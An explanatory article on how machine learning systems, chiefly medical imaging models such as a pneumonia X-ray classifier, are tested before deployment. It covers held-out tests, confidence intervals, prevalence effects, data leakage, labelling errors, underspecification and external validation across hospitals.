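# Methods for verifying the reliability of machine learning systems before deployment

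## What it means to check a learned model before release

Verifying a machine learning system before deployment means gathering evidence that it will do its task well enough in the conditions where people will use it. Such systems read medical scans, score loan applications, help to steer cars and answer questions in ordinary language. Most of what is different about checking them comes from the fact that a computer derived their rules from examples, rather than a programmer writing them.

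### How a model comes out of examples

A program that flags pneumonia, an infection of the lungs, on chest X-rays is one example of a learned model. Its developers start by collecting tens of thousands of old X-rays, each labeled "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia" by a doctor. They also need a neural network, which is a very long formula with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. The weights are random at first, so the output is useless. During training, the computer runs one X-ray at a time through the formula to get a score between 0 and 1, measures how far that score is from the label (1 for pneumonia, 0 for none), and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have narrowed the gap. After enough passes through the collection, the scores match the labels well.

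Next the developers tune the model. They try settings that training does not adjust, such as the size of the network, and keep the version that does best on a separate batch of images. Then they freeze the model and measure its performance on the held-out test set, which contains images that played no part in training or tuning. *Inconsistency in the use of the term "validation"* (Kim, Jang and colleagues, 2020) gives training, tuning and testing as the usual sequence for medical imaging.

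Training a model produces a file of numbers. The file contains no explicit rule that a cloudy patch in the lower left lung means pneumonia, and an inspector who opened it would learn almost nothing about how the model will score the next patient.

### Why nobody can write the full specification

Ordinary software usually has a specification, which states what the program must do for any input it may receive. If a payroll program must deduct a fixed percentage above a fixed income, a tester can work out the right answer for any salary and compare it with the program's output. ISO 26262, the international standard for functional safety in road vehicles, is written on the assumption that such a document exists. Engineers refine each safety requirement into more detailed ones and check every stage against its specification.

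*An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) found that a learned component has a training set where its specification should be, and a set of examples is always incomplete. A specification covers a potentially infinite range of cases, as *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) adds, but ten thousand labelled photographs cover only those photographs. A model that reproduces its training labels hasn't been checked, because training forces it to reproduce them. Dangerous situations are often rare, so the examples may include too few of them. Training twice on the same data can also produce two different models, which makes it hard to reuse an old safety assessment for a new version.

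Salay and colleagues doubt that a complete specification exists for recognising a pedestrian, because people grasp such categories partly through rules and partly through examples. Developers can still write partial specifications. If a pedestrian must be less than nine feet tall, for example, a program can discard any taller detection. *Machine Learning Testing* (2019), a survey of the field, describes a related method for cases where the tester has no independent source of right answers, which is to check a relation between outputs. For instance, brightening an X-ray slightly should not change the model's diagnosis, whatever the correct diagnosis is.

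Doctors can disagree about whether a chest X-ray shows pneumonia. In *Chest radiograph reading panel performance in a Bangladesh pneumococcal vaccine effectiveness study*, eight physicians trained in the World Health Organization's method read 9,723 X-rays of small children, with two physicians judging each image. On the readable images, the two agreed about the presence or absence of pneumonia 79% of the time. Most of the children did not have pneumonia, so chance alone would produce much agreement. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.35, though it rose to 0.57 after an adjustment for the uneven mix of cases. In a primary-care study, *Pulse Oximetry as an Aid to Rule Out Pneumonia*, two radiologists agreed on 85% of X-rays overall but on only 60% of the positive ones.

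The outputs of a model that copied one of the Bangladesh readers perfectly would therefore still differ from another reader's answers on about a fifth of the images. This affects testing as well as training, because testers score outputs against a reference standard, the best available statement of the true answer. In Bangladesh, a third reader settled disagreements, and an expert made the final call on some of them. That procedure is sensible, but the answer treated as true for a difficult image then depends on it.

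Developers can promise only that a learned model will meet certain error rates. The University of York's *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) suggests that the safety requirements for an X-ray cancer screening system should set its true positive and false positive rates. Testers can check these rates on a sample of cases, but the rates do not show which patients will get wrong results, and a rate measured on one group of people may not hold for another. Security certifiers have not solved this problem either. Under Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of IT products, a claim is a list of items such as key sizes, which the tester checks one by one. *SoK* (2026), a review of that scheme, treats what to claim for a learned classifier and how to check the claim as open questions.

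The difference between checking a learned model and checking ordinary software is easy to exaggerate. Shaw (2026) points out in *Correctness, confidence, and context* that engineers seldom prove conventional programs correct either, and mostly stop when the result is good enough. In July 2024, a faulty configuration file from the security firm CrowdStrike caused outages on 8.5 million Windows machines. The firm had validated its code months before, but the new file contained only data. Shaw does consider the statistical foundation of generative AI new, because the results are predictions and any assurance about them has to be a statement of probability.

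Requirements engineers aim to show that *D, S ⊨ R*, where *D* is the assumptions about the surrounding world, *S* is the machine's specification, and *R* is what people want to be true once the machine is running. The formula means that if the assumptions hold, a machine that meets its specification delivers the requirement. *From Failure to Alignment* (2026) applies this to learned systems, whose *D* includes unstated assumptions about the training data and the place of use. If the developers of the pneumonia model assumed one make of scanner without saying so, *R* can fail at a hospital that uses another make, even though every check of *S* was sound.

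### The vocabulary, and the trouble with "validation"

Every check depends on the system's intended use, meaning the task, users, patients or other inputs, and setting for which it is offered. "Finds pneumonia" is too vague. "Moves adult emergency patients with probable pneumonia up the radiologist's queue" is specific enough, and it requires less of the system than replacing the radiologist would. Under the definitions in the EU's AI Act (European Commission, *Article 3*), a company's instructions and promotional material both help determine the intended use.

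Reliability is how consistently a system performs its stated task well enough under the conditions in which people will use it. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, uses an international definition by which a reliable item performs "as required, without failure" for a given time under given conditions. Read literally, that would disqualify nearly every learned model, since nearly all make some errors. The requirement must therefore specify how many errors are tolerable, and of what kind.

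Verification is checking that a system meets a stated specification, although people also use the word loosely for all checking before release. Validation is checking that the system does what its users need in its intended setting. A system can pass verification and fail validation. *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?* (Ratti and Zuchowski, 2026) discusses a well-known model that ranked pneumonia patients by their risk of dying and rated those with asthma as low risk. Their risk in the records was low because hospitals treated them aggressively. The ranking could meet its specification as a forecast under existing care but still be unsafe for triage, which means deciding who needs that care, because it would give asthmatic patients low priority.

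In an audit, people other than a system's developers examine the system and its records against stated criteria.

The word "validation" can mislead because machine learning researchers use it for tuning, and call the tuning data the "validation set", while in medicine and everyday speech it suggests a test of the finished product. Kim and colleagues reviewed 201 medical imaging papers and found that 118 used the word only for tuning, 74 only for testing and 9 for both. Of the 83 papers in which it could mean testing, 23 had no held-out test set, so a reader who took "validated" at face value would have thought those models better tested than they were.

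Most of those papers date from 2018, but the ambiguity of "validation" has since entered official texts. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, wants companies not to use the word for tuning. Its draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) uses "validation" to mean objective evidence that a device can consistently meet the requirements of a specific intended use. The EU's AI Act uses "validation data" for tuning data and "testing data" for the data used in an independent check before sale. A company that sells one product in both markets therefore has to use "validation" in both senses, although only the FDA's sense bears on whether the product is ready for release.

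### Four measures and a worked example

Suppose the developers of the pneumonia model test it on 1,000 patients, of whom 100 are ill according to the reference standard. These are the results.

| | Pneumonia | No pneumonia | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 90 | 180 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 810 | 820 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with pneumonia whom the model flags, here 90 of 100, or 90%. Specificity is the share of patients without it whom the model does not flag, here 810 of 900, also 90%. Half of the 180 flags are false alarms despite these high figures, because patients without pneumonia outnumber those with it nine to one. The sensitivity is also uncertain by several percentage points, because it is based on only 100 patients.

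Both measures depend on a threshold, the score above which the model raises a flag. With a lower threshold, the model catches more pneumonia but raises more false alarms. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with pneumonia above a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 20 in 100 of the patients it gives a 20% chance of pneumonia turn out to have it. A good AUROC does not guarantee good calibration. Halving every score from a well-calibrated model would not change the ranking of patients, and hence the AUROC, but would make the predicted probabilities too low.

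### Three ways the data can change

All these figures describe the patients in the test. Distribution shift is a difference between the data on which developers built a model and the data it meets in use. Write *X* for the input (the X-ray) and *Y* for the outcome (pneumonia or not). *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts* defines a shift as any change in the joint distribution *P(X, Y)*, which one can split in two ways:

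*P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y | X) = P(Y) · P(X | Y)*

The common kinds of shift differ in which piece changes.

When a hospital buys a new scanner, the distribution of its input images, *P(X)*, changes. The patients are as ill as before, but the images are sharper or darker than those the model was trained on. *Causality matters in medical imaging* calls this acquisition shift and counts it among the best-studied problems in the field. Textbooks usually assume that *P(Y | X)*, the distribution of outcomes given the inputs, stays the same when the inputs change. *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* recommends dropping that assumption, since an unmeasured factor may change both the patients and their outcomes.

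The frequency of the condition, *P(Y)*, can also change. If the pneumonia model is used in a family doctor's practice where 20 patients in 1,000 have the disease, and its sensitivity and specificity stay at 90%, it raises 18 correct flags and 98 false ones. A flagged patient had a 50% chance of pneumonia in the original test but has about a 16% chance here, even though the model hasn't changed. According to *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites*, calibration suffers most from this kind of shift, although this is easy to correct in simple linear models. The same article adds that the frequency of a disease's causes is what really varies from place to place. If the practice sees mostly viral pneumonia and the model learned mostly from bacterial cases, the X-rays of patients with pneumonia there may look different too, so 90% sensitivity is no longer a safe assumption.

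The third possibility is a change in the relation between inputs and outcome, *P(Y | X)*. Suppose a model predicts from X-rays and blood tests which pneumonia patients will die within a month. If a new treatment halves the deaths, the model's predictions will be far too high for patients with the same X-rays and blood results as last year's. *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* describes how models of hospital occupancy became inaccurate during the COVID-19 pandemic because admissions shifted sharply towards higher-risk patients. The relation can also change in the data without any change in the patients. If one hospital's radiologists grade images by a different policy, the same X-ray gets a different label, and someone may have to relabel part of the data by hand.

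### Reliable where, exactly?

Because any of this can happen between testing and use on the ward, a claim of reliability must specify the setting it applies to. Ratti and Zuchowski draw a comparison with drug development. A molecule works as a treatment only at certain doses, for certain patients and for certain purposes, and much of the work of clinical trials is finding those limits. For learned models, they distinguish "ensemble-reliability", a system's disposition to give adequate outputs consistently in its original context, from "use-reliability", the same disposition in a new context.

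Evidence that a model works in one setting applies to another only to the extent that the two are similar, so a buyer needs a record of who used the model originally, for what purpose, on what equipment, with data from where, and how well it performed for each group of patients. Some systems meant to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays had relied on differences between data sets that probably came from how staff positioned the patients. Ratti and Zuchowski think that more diverse sources and clearer records of the data could have made such errors less likely, but their account is philosophical and gives no measure of how similar two settings must be. Physicians make that judgment for drugs, but the buyer of a model can test it in the new setting, which is better than judging the similarity from records alone.

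### The order of the evidence

The FDA divides a device's life into development, validation, description of the final device, and management after it reaches the market. The main kinds of evidence about a product become available over these stages in roughly the following order.

| Evidence | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Test on held-out data | Does the finished model work on new cases like those it came from? |
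| External validation, on data from sites that played no part in development | Does it work elsewhere? |
| Local validation, on data from the site that plans to use it | Does it work here? |
| Stress test, on inputs that testers have altered or picked to be hard | What makes it fail? |
| Uncertainty estimates | How far can a user trust this particular output? |
| Mathematical proof | Does a stated property hold for every input in a defined range? |
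| Silent trial, on live cases but with no effect on anyone's care | Does it work in the daily run of the place? |
| Randomised trial | Are people better off when staff use it? |
| Safety case (a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe) and audit | Does the evidence add up, and do outsiders agree? |
| Premarket review by a regulator or appointed body | May the company sell it for this use? |
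| Monitoring after release | Does it still work? |

The order of these checks is not fixed, and a product can reach the market without several of them. Published guidance is not always stricter. *Evaluation Frameworks for Clinical AI* (2026) compared 46 sets of guidance on evaluating or reporting medical AI. Only 11.4% called for independent external data and also addressed the design of the underlying study. Most noted the need for external data but did not address how it was collected.

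## Tests on data set aside from development

The first evidence about a finished model usually comes from its held-out test set. Counting the model's errors is easy, but most problems arise when people choose and label the test cases or report the result.

### How to run one

One patient often contributes several images, and all of them belong on the same side of the split between development and test data. If a woman with a pacemaker has three X-rays, a model trained on two of them can recognize the pacemaker in the third and repeat her diagnosis without having learned anything about lungs. A popular collection of malaria images contains 27,558 blood cells from the slides of about 200 patients. *MalariaNet* (2026) reports that researchers usually divide the collection at random by cell, even though every file name includes the slide's identifier.

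Someone then has to restrict access to the test data, ideally a person outside the development team who holds the images and labels and runs the frozen model once. A team that looks at the score and then changes the model has turned its test data into tuning data. Suppose a team builds 20 versions, each with a true sensitivity of 90%, and tests them all on the same 100 ill patients. If the versions' errors are unrelated, there is about a 70% chance that at least one version scores 95% or better. A team that publishes the best score will overstate its model's sensitivity, even if it didn't mean to cheat.

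Before anyone unseals the labels, the team writes an analysis plan that specifies the threshold, the main measure, the subgroups, how to treat unreadable images, and what result will count as a pass. Making any of these choices afterwards can make the model look better than it is. For instance, dropping blurred X-rays removes hard cases that the hospital will still have to handle.

The tester then compares each output with the reference standard and calculates the measures, with an interval around each. Many papers omit the interval. In *Why almost all ML models for medicine are wrong*, Cabitza, Jurman and colleagues (2026) complain that medical studies usually report accuracy to two or three decimal places without a measure of uncertainty, then rank models by those figures.

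### What 90 out of 100 establishes

The pneumonia model flagged 90 of the 100 ill patients in its test. Another 100 patients from the same hospital might have given 87 or 93. A 95% confidence interval expresses this play of chance: it is a range calculated by a method that, over many repeated tests, captures the true value 95% of the time. For an observed proportion *p̂* among *n* cases, one good method is Wilson's formula, with *z* = 1.96:

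*[ p̂ + z²/2n ± z √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)*

For 90 out of 100, the interval is about 83% to 94%. If ten of the ill patients were children and the model flagged nine of them, the sensitivity for children would also be 90%, but the interval would be about 60% to 98%. A brochure could truthfully state that the model performed equally well in the children tested, but a buyer would learn very little from this about how well it detects illness in other children.

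The interval matters most when there is a pass mark. Suppose the plan requires the lower end to be at least 85%. The model fails, despite its score of 90%, because 100 ill patients are too few. Finding 180 of 200 would just pass, but at a prevalence of 10% that requires testing 2,000 patients. Researchers seldom plan for such numbers. In radiomics, which extracts numerical features from medical scans, only 9.5% of 116 studies from leading journals justified their sample size, according to *Why Radiomics Rarely Reaches the Clinic* (2026).

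Wilson's formula also assumes that the cases are independent. Malaria cells from the same slide share a patient and a stain, so an interval that treats all 27,558 cells as independent would be too narrow. Intervals of this kind do not account for how performance might differ at another hospital.

### How prevalence changes the meaning of an alarm

Prevalence is the share of patients who have the condition. Together with sensitivity and specificity, it determines the share of alarms that are right, known as the positive predictive value:

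*PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [ sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence) ]*

Half of the pneumonia model's alarms are right at a prevalence of 10%, and about 16% are right at 2%. At 1%, the model finds 9 of the 10 ill patients in every 1,000 and raises 99 false alarms, so about 8% of its alarms are right. For half of them to be right at that prevalence, its specificity would have to rise from 90% to about 99.1%.

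Developers can also overestimate how often a model's alarms are right. Ill patients are scarce, so researchers often build a test set with equal numbers of ill and well people. In such a set, 90% of this model's alarms would be right, a higher share than on any ward with ordinary patients. Cabitza and colleagues recommend reporting results across the range of prevalence that is credible for the intended setting. This takes little work because it needs only the formula above, but it assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same as prevalence varies.

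### No failures yet

Now suppose that the model had missed none of the 100 ill patients. Its true miss rate could still be above zero. If it misses each ill patient independently with probability *p*, the chance of no misses among *n* patients is *(1 − p)ⁿ*. To find the largest *p* that the result leaves plausible, set that chance to 5%:

*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05*

*n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3*

For small *p*, *ln(1 − p)* is close to *−p*, so *p ≈ 3/n*. This is the "rule of three". After no failures in *n* independent trials, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about *3/n*. For the pneumonia model, detecting the disease in all 100 ill patients tested is therefore compatible with a true miss rate of 3%. A single failure raises the bound to about *4.7/n*.

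The rule also gives the number of cases needed to support a given limit on the error rate. A hospital that wanted assurance of fewer than one miss in 10,000 pneumonia patients would need to test 30,000 such patients without a miss, which at 10% prevalence means testing 300,000 people.

Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation made the same calculation for self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers were causing about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars have no higher a death rate, their makers would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. This would take a fleet of 100 cars about twelve and a half years, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour. Strictly, the count starts again whenever the software changes.

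### Aircraft and the limits of testing

Requirements in aviation are stricter still. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system that may fail with a probability of at most one in a billion during a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for about ten billion hours on average before failing. They calculated that testing one copy until it failed would take over 1.1 million years on average, and that testing 10,000 copies until the first failure would still take 114 years. Stopping at the first failure would also give a very poor estimate of the failure rate.

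Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, showed why it is reasonable to require a rate as low as one catastrophic failure per billion hours. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft carries many critical systems.

Engineers also repair a program as they test it, so its reliability grows, but with diminishing returns. Littlewood and Strigini applied a model of this growth to a command and control system. After 40 failures, the expected time to the next one was 289 units, and testing had taken 22 times that long. After 130 failures, the expected time was 1,054 units, and testing had taken 70 times that long. Progress slows because faults that cause frequent failures show up early, leaving those that rarely cause one. In data from some large systems,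 about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini saw no way to gain confidence in a repair except a long further run without failure. Retraining a learned model after a failure raises the same problem, since it may change any of the weights.

Fast testing helps in some cases. Butler and Finelli found that if a system receives only one input a day, and a tester can run each input in a tenth of a second, the million-year test takes about 16 months. The pneumonia model is closer to this system than to a flight computer, because a machine can score thousands of stored X-rays quickly. But patients with pneumonia are still scarce, as are doctors to establish the right answers.

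Testing can still measure errors that happen often. A few thousand well-chosen patients are enough to tell a sensitivity of 90% from one of 80%. The argument applies to claims about very rare failures. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that even combining test results with other kinds of evidence was not enough to support such claims.

### Leakage

The calculations so far assume that the test cases are new to the model. Leakage occurs when the model receives information during development or testing that it should not have, which makes its score too high. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) collects reviews of such errors from 17 fields. Some researchers had no separate test set, or prepared the training and test data together. Others gave the model an input that stood in for the answer, such as a drug that doctors prescribe only after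 the diagnosis. Kapoor and Narayanan also count it as leakage when the test cases come from a different population than the one the claim is about.

Leakage can be hard to spot. In studies that predicted civil wars, complex models appeared to beat logistic regression, an older and simpler statistical method. One team had filled in missing values in its training and test data together, which let information from the test cases into the training data. When Kapoor and Narayanan corrected this and similar errors in other papers, the complex models did not do substantively better than logistic regression. The errors could not have been found without the code and data, because they were not evident from the papers.

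They counted 329 affected papers in 2022. The journal version, *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (2023), lists 294. Their running list, on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* page, had reached 648 papers in 30 fields by May 2024. These totals don't give a rate, because they come from reviews that happened to look for errors. Entries can also be revised, and the count for one radiology review fell from 62 affected papers to 16. In *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, they suggest that about 650 is a vast underestimate, since systematic searches in many fields find leakage in most of the papers sampled.

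Leakage can raise a score considerably. Young, Gates and colleagues (2025), in *Data Leakage in Deep Learning for Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis*, reviewed 44 studies. Accuracy was between 66% and 90% where researchers had clearly split the data by patient, and between 95% and 99% where the risk of leakage was high. The studies used different data, so this comparison is loose, but one study tried both kinds of split on its own data. Its accuracy was 94% when slices of the same brain scan could fall on both sides of the split, and 66% when they could not.

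Leakage between training and test data often has a smaller effect. *Does the Quantum Layer Help?* (2026), a study of brain tumour scans, estimated that it inflated accuracy by 3 to 8 percentage points. Accuracy fell on images that had a copy or another image of the same patient in the training data, and hardly changed on the 750 images with neither, which is good evidence that leakage was the cause. The researchers had first estimated the effect at under half a percentage point, partly because their search for duplicates had missed some.

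There are signs of better practice. *Are AI Neuroimaging Models Ready for Clinical Use?* (2026) rated 85 of 91 studies as having a low risk of leakage. However, the reviewers based these ratings on what the studies reported about their methods, and the civil war papers would have passed the same check.

### Errors in the reference standard

Keeping test data separate from development data does not help if the labels are wrong. Suppose a model is perfect, but the radiologist whose readings serve as the reference standard misses 10 of the 100 patients with pneumonia and wrongly labels 18 of the 900 others as ill. The reference standard then lists 108 patients as ill, of whom the model flags 90, so its measured sensitivity is 83%. A model that had learned to copy this radiologist exactly would score 100% while missing ten ill patients. The copying model is more worrying because developers often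 take training and test labels from the same readers, and the score does not reveal the errors.

The two Bangladesh readers disagreed on about a fifth of the X-rays, so errors on this scale are plausible. Cabitza and colleagues recommend several expert readers per case, autopsy findings where they exist, and labels that record doubt. Adding readers reduces random errors but does not remove an error that all the readers share, so an independent source such as an autopsy or a laboratory test is worth the effort.

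### Inputs that record a doctor's suspicion

A model can also score well by using what clinicians have already worked out. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a skin cancer model that relied on the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious moles. Signs of clinicians' judgment are harder to see in hospital records. A nurse who is worried about a patient takes more frequent readings, and a doctor who suspects sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, orders a blood culture. A model that uses the order as an input will predict sepsis rather well because the order reflects the doctor's suspicion.

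*When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a model's use of clinicians' orders from ordinary leakage. The order is already in the record when the model makes its prediction, so checking the timestamps reveals nothing wrong. But to support a claim that the model warns staff before they notice a problem, the test score has to come from data recorded before they noticed.

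An early sepsis model from Epic, a maker of hospital record software, had an AUROC of 0.62 when evaluators included all predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. When they left out predictions made after the first sign that staff were planning treatment, the AUROC fell to 0.47, slightly worse than chance. An updated version showed a much smaller drop, from 0.82–0.92 to 0.80–0.90, when evaluators counted only predictions made before the first relevant order. Because the drop varies between models, developers have to measure it for each one.

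Yang and colleagues warn against treating such a drop as the exact contribution of the doctors' judgment, because cutting off the later predictions also changes which patients and hours are in the test. An order is also only a proxy for suspicion, since a doctor may have been worried for hours before writing anything down.

### Equal scores, different models

Even when a held-out test is flawless, models that score equally well on it may behave differently on other data. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when it can produce many such models. They trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier on the same photographs, changing only the random seed, a number that fixes the chance elements of training, such as the starting weights. The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated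 versions of the images, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary images barely predicted its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

The researchers repeated the exercise with ten copies of a model for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease. Two of the copies had nearly identical calibration on the four types of camera in the training data but clearly different calibration on a fifth type. The evidence from a skin disease model was weaker, because the researchers call that analysis exploratory, though accuracy on one skin type varied between copies by more than chance would easily explain.

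It matters to a patient whether training the model with a different random seed would have changed the advice. Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, retrained several models 100 times each and compared the predictions for the same 10,000 test cases. They drew new training data each time in one arm, and kept the data fixed and varied only the seed in the other. They measured the width of the range containing the middle 95% of a patient's predicted risks, and how often the predictions of two retrained models fell on opposite sides of the decision threshold.

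In simulated data with 500 training cases, every model had an average accuracy between 72% and 74% for patients whose true risk was between 40% and 50%, just below the threshold of about 53%.

| Model and what varied | Width of predicted risks | Pairs of models that disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, new training data | 26 points | 30% |
| Two-layer neural network, new training data | 49 points | 40% |
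| Logistic regression, seed only | 0 points | 0% |
| Two-layer neural network, seed only | 14 points | 6% |

Miller and Blume describe the variation from the seed alone as comparable to that from new training data, although it was much smaller with 500 training cases, at 14 points against 49. With 5,000 cases the two were closer, at 9 and 15 points. Logistic regression was also affected when they fitted it with a randomised procedure instead of a deterministic one. Its predictions at 5,000 cases varied by about 10 points, slightly more than the neural network's.

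Miller and Blume also used records of real heart attack patients, of whom 7% died within 30 days. The neural network's predictions again varied more than those of logistic regression, but mostly among high-risk patients. Their estimated risk was so far above the treatment threshold of about 7% that the variation didn't change the treatment decision. Whether instability matters therefore depends on where patients lie relative to the threshold, and a developer can find out only by retraining the model. Retraining takes little computation for their largest network, which has about 34,000 weights, but may take too much for a very large one.

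## Tests at sites the model has not seen

A held-out test set usually comes from the same hospitals as the training data, so it reflects the same scanners, patients and labelling habits. A model that depends on any of these will still score well. Testers can detect this dependence by evaluating the model on cases from another time or place.

Temporal validation tests a model on later data from the same place. Shenouda, Flerlage and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of a deep learning model for COVID-19 classification on chest radiographs*, developed a model on X-rays of 9,860 patients and then tested it on X-rays of 5,893 more recent patients. Such a test can detect the effects of a new scanner or a change in treatment, but it doesn't measure how the model performs at other hospitals. External validation uses data from a different site, though not necessarily the one that plans to use the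 model. A model from Boston that does well in Chicago has passed an external test, but a hospital in Nairobi still has no evidence of how it would perform there.

### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained neural networks on chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, first separately and then together. They measured each network's AUROC on held-out patients from both hospitals and on X-rays from a network of providers in Indiana. The three collections held 158,323 images.

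| Trained on | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both combined | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Each network trained at one hospital did clearly worse at the other. Both also scored lower in Indiana, but only 39 of the X-rays there showed pneumonia, so those differences could be due to chance.

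The network trained on both hospitals had the largest apparent drop, from 0.931 on their combined patients to 0.815 in Indiana, but the 0.931 was misleading. The network scored well below that at each hospital alone, and it detected pneumonia about as well in Indiana as at Mount Sinai. Pneumonia appeared on 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays and 1.2% of the NIH ones, partly because the Mount Sinai labels counted cases in which the radiologist had mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility. A network could therefore rank the combined patients well by identifying the hospital each X-ray came from. A rule that ignored the images and scored every patient by the hospital's prevalence reached 0.861.

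A network trained to tell the hospitals apart correctly identified the source of over 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays. One clue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right. Cropping out the token would have done little to hide the hospital, because the network could identify it from most regions of an image alone.

Zech and colleagues then drew groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two. When 5% of patients at each hospital had pneumonia, the AUROC was 0.739 on new patients from those hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUROC rose to 0.899 on new patients from the same hospitals but fell to 0.641 in Indiana. This is better evidence than the original comparison because the researchers controlled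 what changed.

### Shortcuts that work in more than one place

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many developers took X-rays of infected patients from one source and X-rays of everyone else from another, so any difference between the sources separated the two groups perfectly. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020; journal version 2021) rebuilt such a model, using 408 positive X-rays from scientific papers and websites and negative ones from the NIH collection. The model lost half of its predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. The researchers expected training on the Valencia images to work better, because the positive and negative cases came from the same region, but those models also did badly on the first set of X-rays.

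The gap remained when DeGrave and colleagues counted only patients in whom a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. This suggests that the Spanish cases were not simply harder because some infected patients have normal X-rays. The gap also remained with simpler models. The researchers then swapped the left-right markers between one positive and one negative X-ray. This divided the predicted odds of COVID-19 by about 280 for the positive image and multiplied them by about a million for the negative one. Swapping random patches of the same size changed the odds far less.

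Some of the shortcuts also worked on the outside data, so a good external result doesn't establish that a model is detecting the disease itself. In both collections, for example, infected patients were positioned differently in the image from other patients, so part of even the reduced score probably had nothing to do with disease. Zech and colleagues describe a similar risk with collapsed lungs, which doctors treat by inserting a chest tube. A model that detects the tube could pass an external test at any hospital that uses tubes, but miss the untreated patients who most need a diagnosis.

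Better data collection helps prevent shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) found shortcuts based on sharpness and contrast in a popular COVID-19 dataset assembled by computer scientists, but none in three datasets curated by medical professionals. But each of its detectors detects only one kind of shortcut, so those three datasets may contain others.

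### How much performance falls

*External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) compared the performance of 86 algorithms from 83 studies on internal and external data. Of these, 70 (81%) performed worse on external data. On a scale from 0 to 1, performance fell by at least 0.05 for 42 algorithms (49%) and by at least 0.10 for 21 (24%).

By chance alone, about half of the algorithms would have scored lower on outside data, so chance is unlikely to explain why 81% did. Distribution shift may not fully explain it either, because leakage or choosing the best of many versions raises the internal score and so produces a drop even if the new hospital's patients are no different. Yu and colleagues found no feature of the studies associated with the size of the drop, so a buyer has no simple way to predict it. Their review also combined different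 performance measures, and the outside data sets were typically smaller than the internal ones.

Newer reviews mostly find that performance falls at new sites, but they differ on how much. *Artificial intelligence models for predicting acute kidney injury* (2025) reports that AUROCs often fell by nearly 0.05 to 0.1. Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, found a median drop of only about 0.03, although just six studies met their criteria. Individual models can still fail seriously when the typical drop is small. In one of the six studies, a model for neck fractures had similar sensitivity internally (85%) and on an external group of older trauma patients (86%), but its specificity fell from 94% to 70%, which means that false alarms among people without a fracture rose from 6% to 30%.

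A model can also become less useful to staff with little change in its AUROC. *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU* (2025), a review of models for intensive care, found a smaller fall in AUROC than its authors had expected. It cites a 2019 competition to predict sepsis in which the AUROC fell only slightly at a new hospital, but the predictions there scored worse than making none at all on a measure that rewarded timely warnings.

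Performance doesn't always fall at a new site. *Imaging-based machine learning for the diagnosis and prognosis of uveal melanoma* (2026), which covers a cancer of the eye, found three studies with external tests. The AUROC rose from 0.864 to 0.931 in one study and barely changed in the other two, although one of those two models was poorly calibrated on the external patients. Yu and colleagues advise caution when scores are higher on external data, because the increase may come from leakage or from an unrepresentative set of patients.

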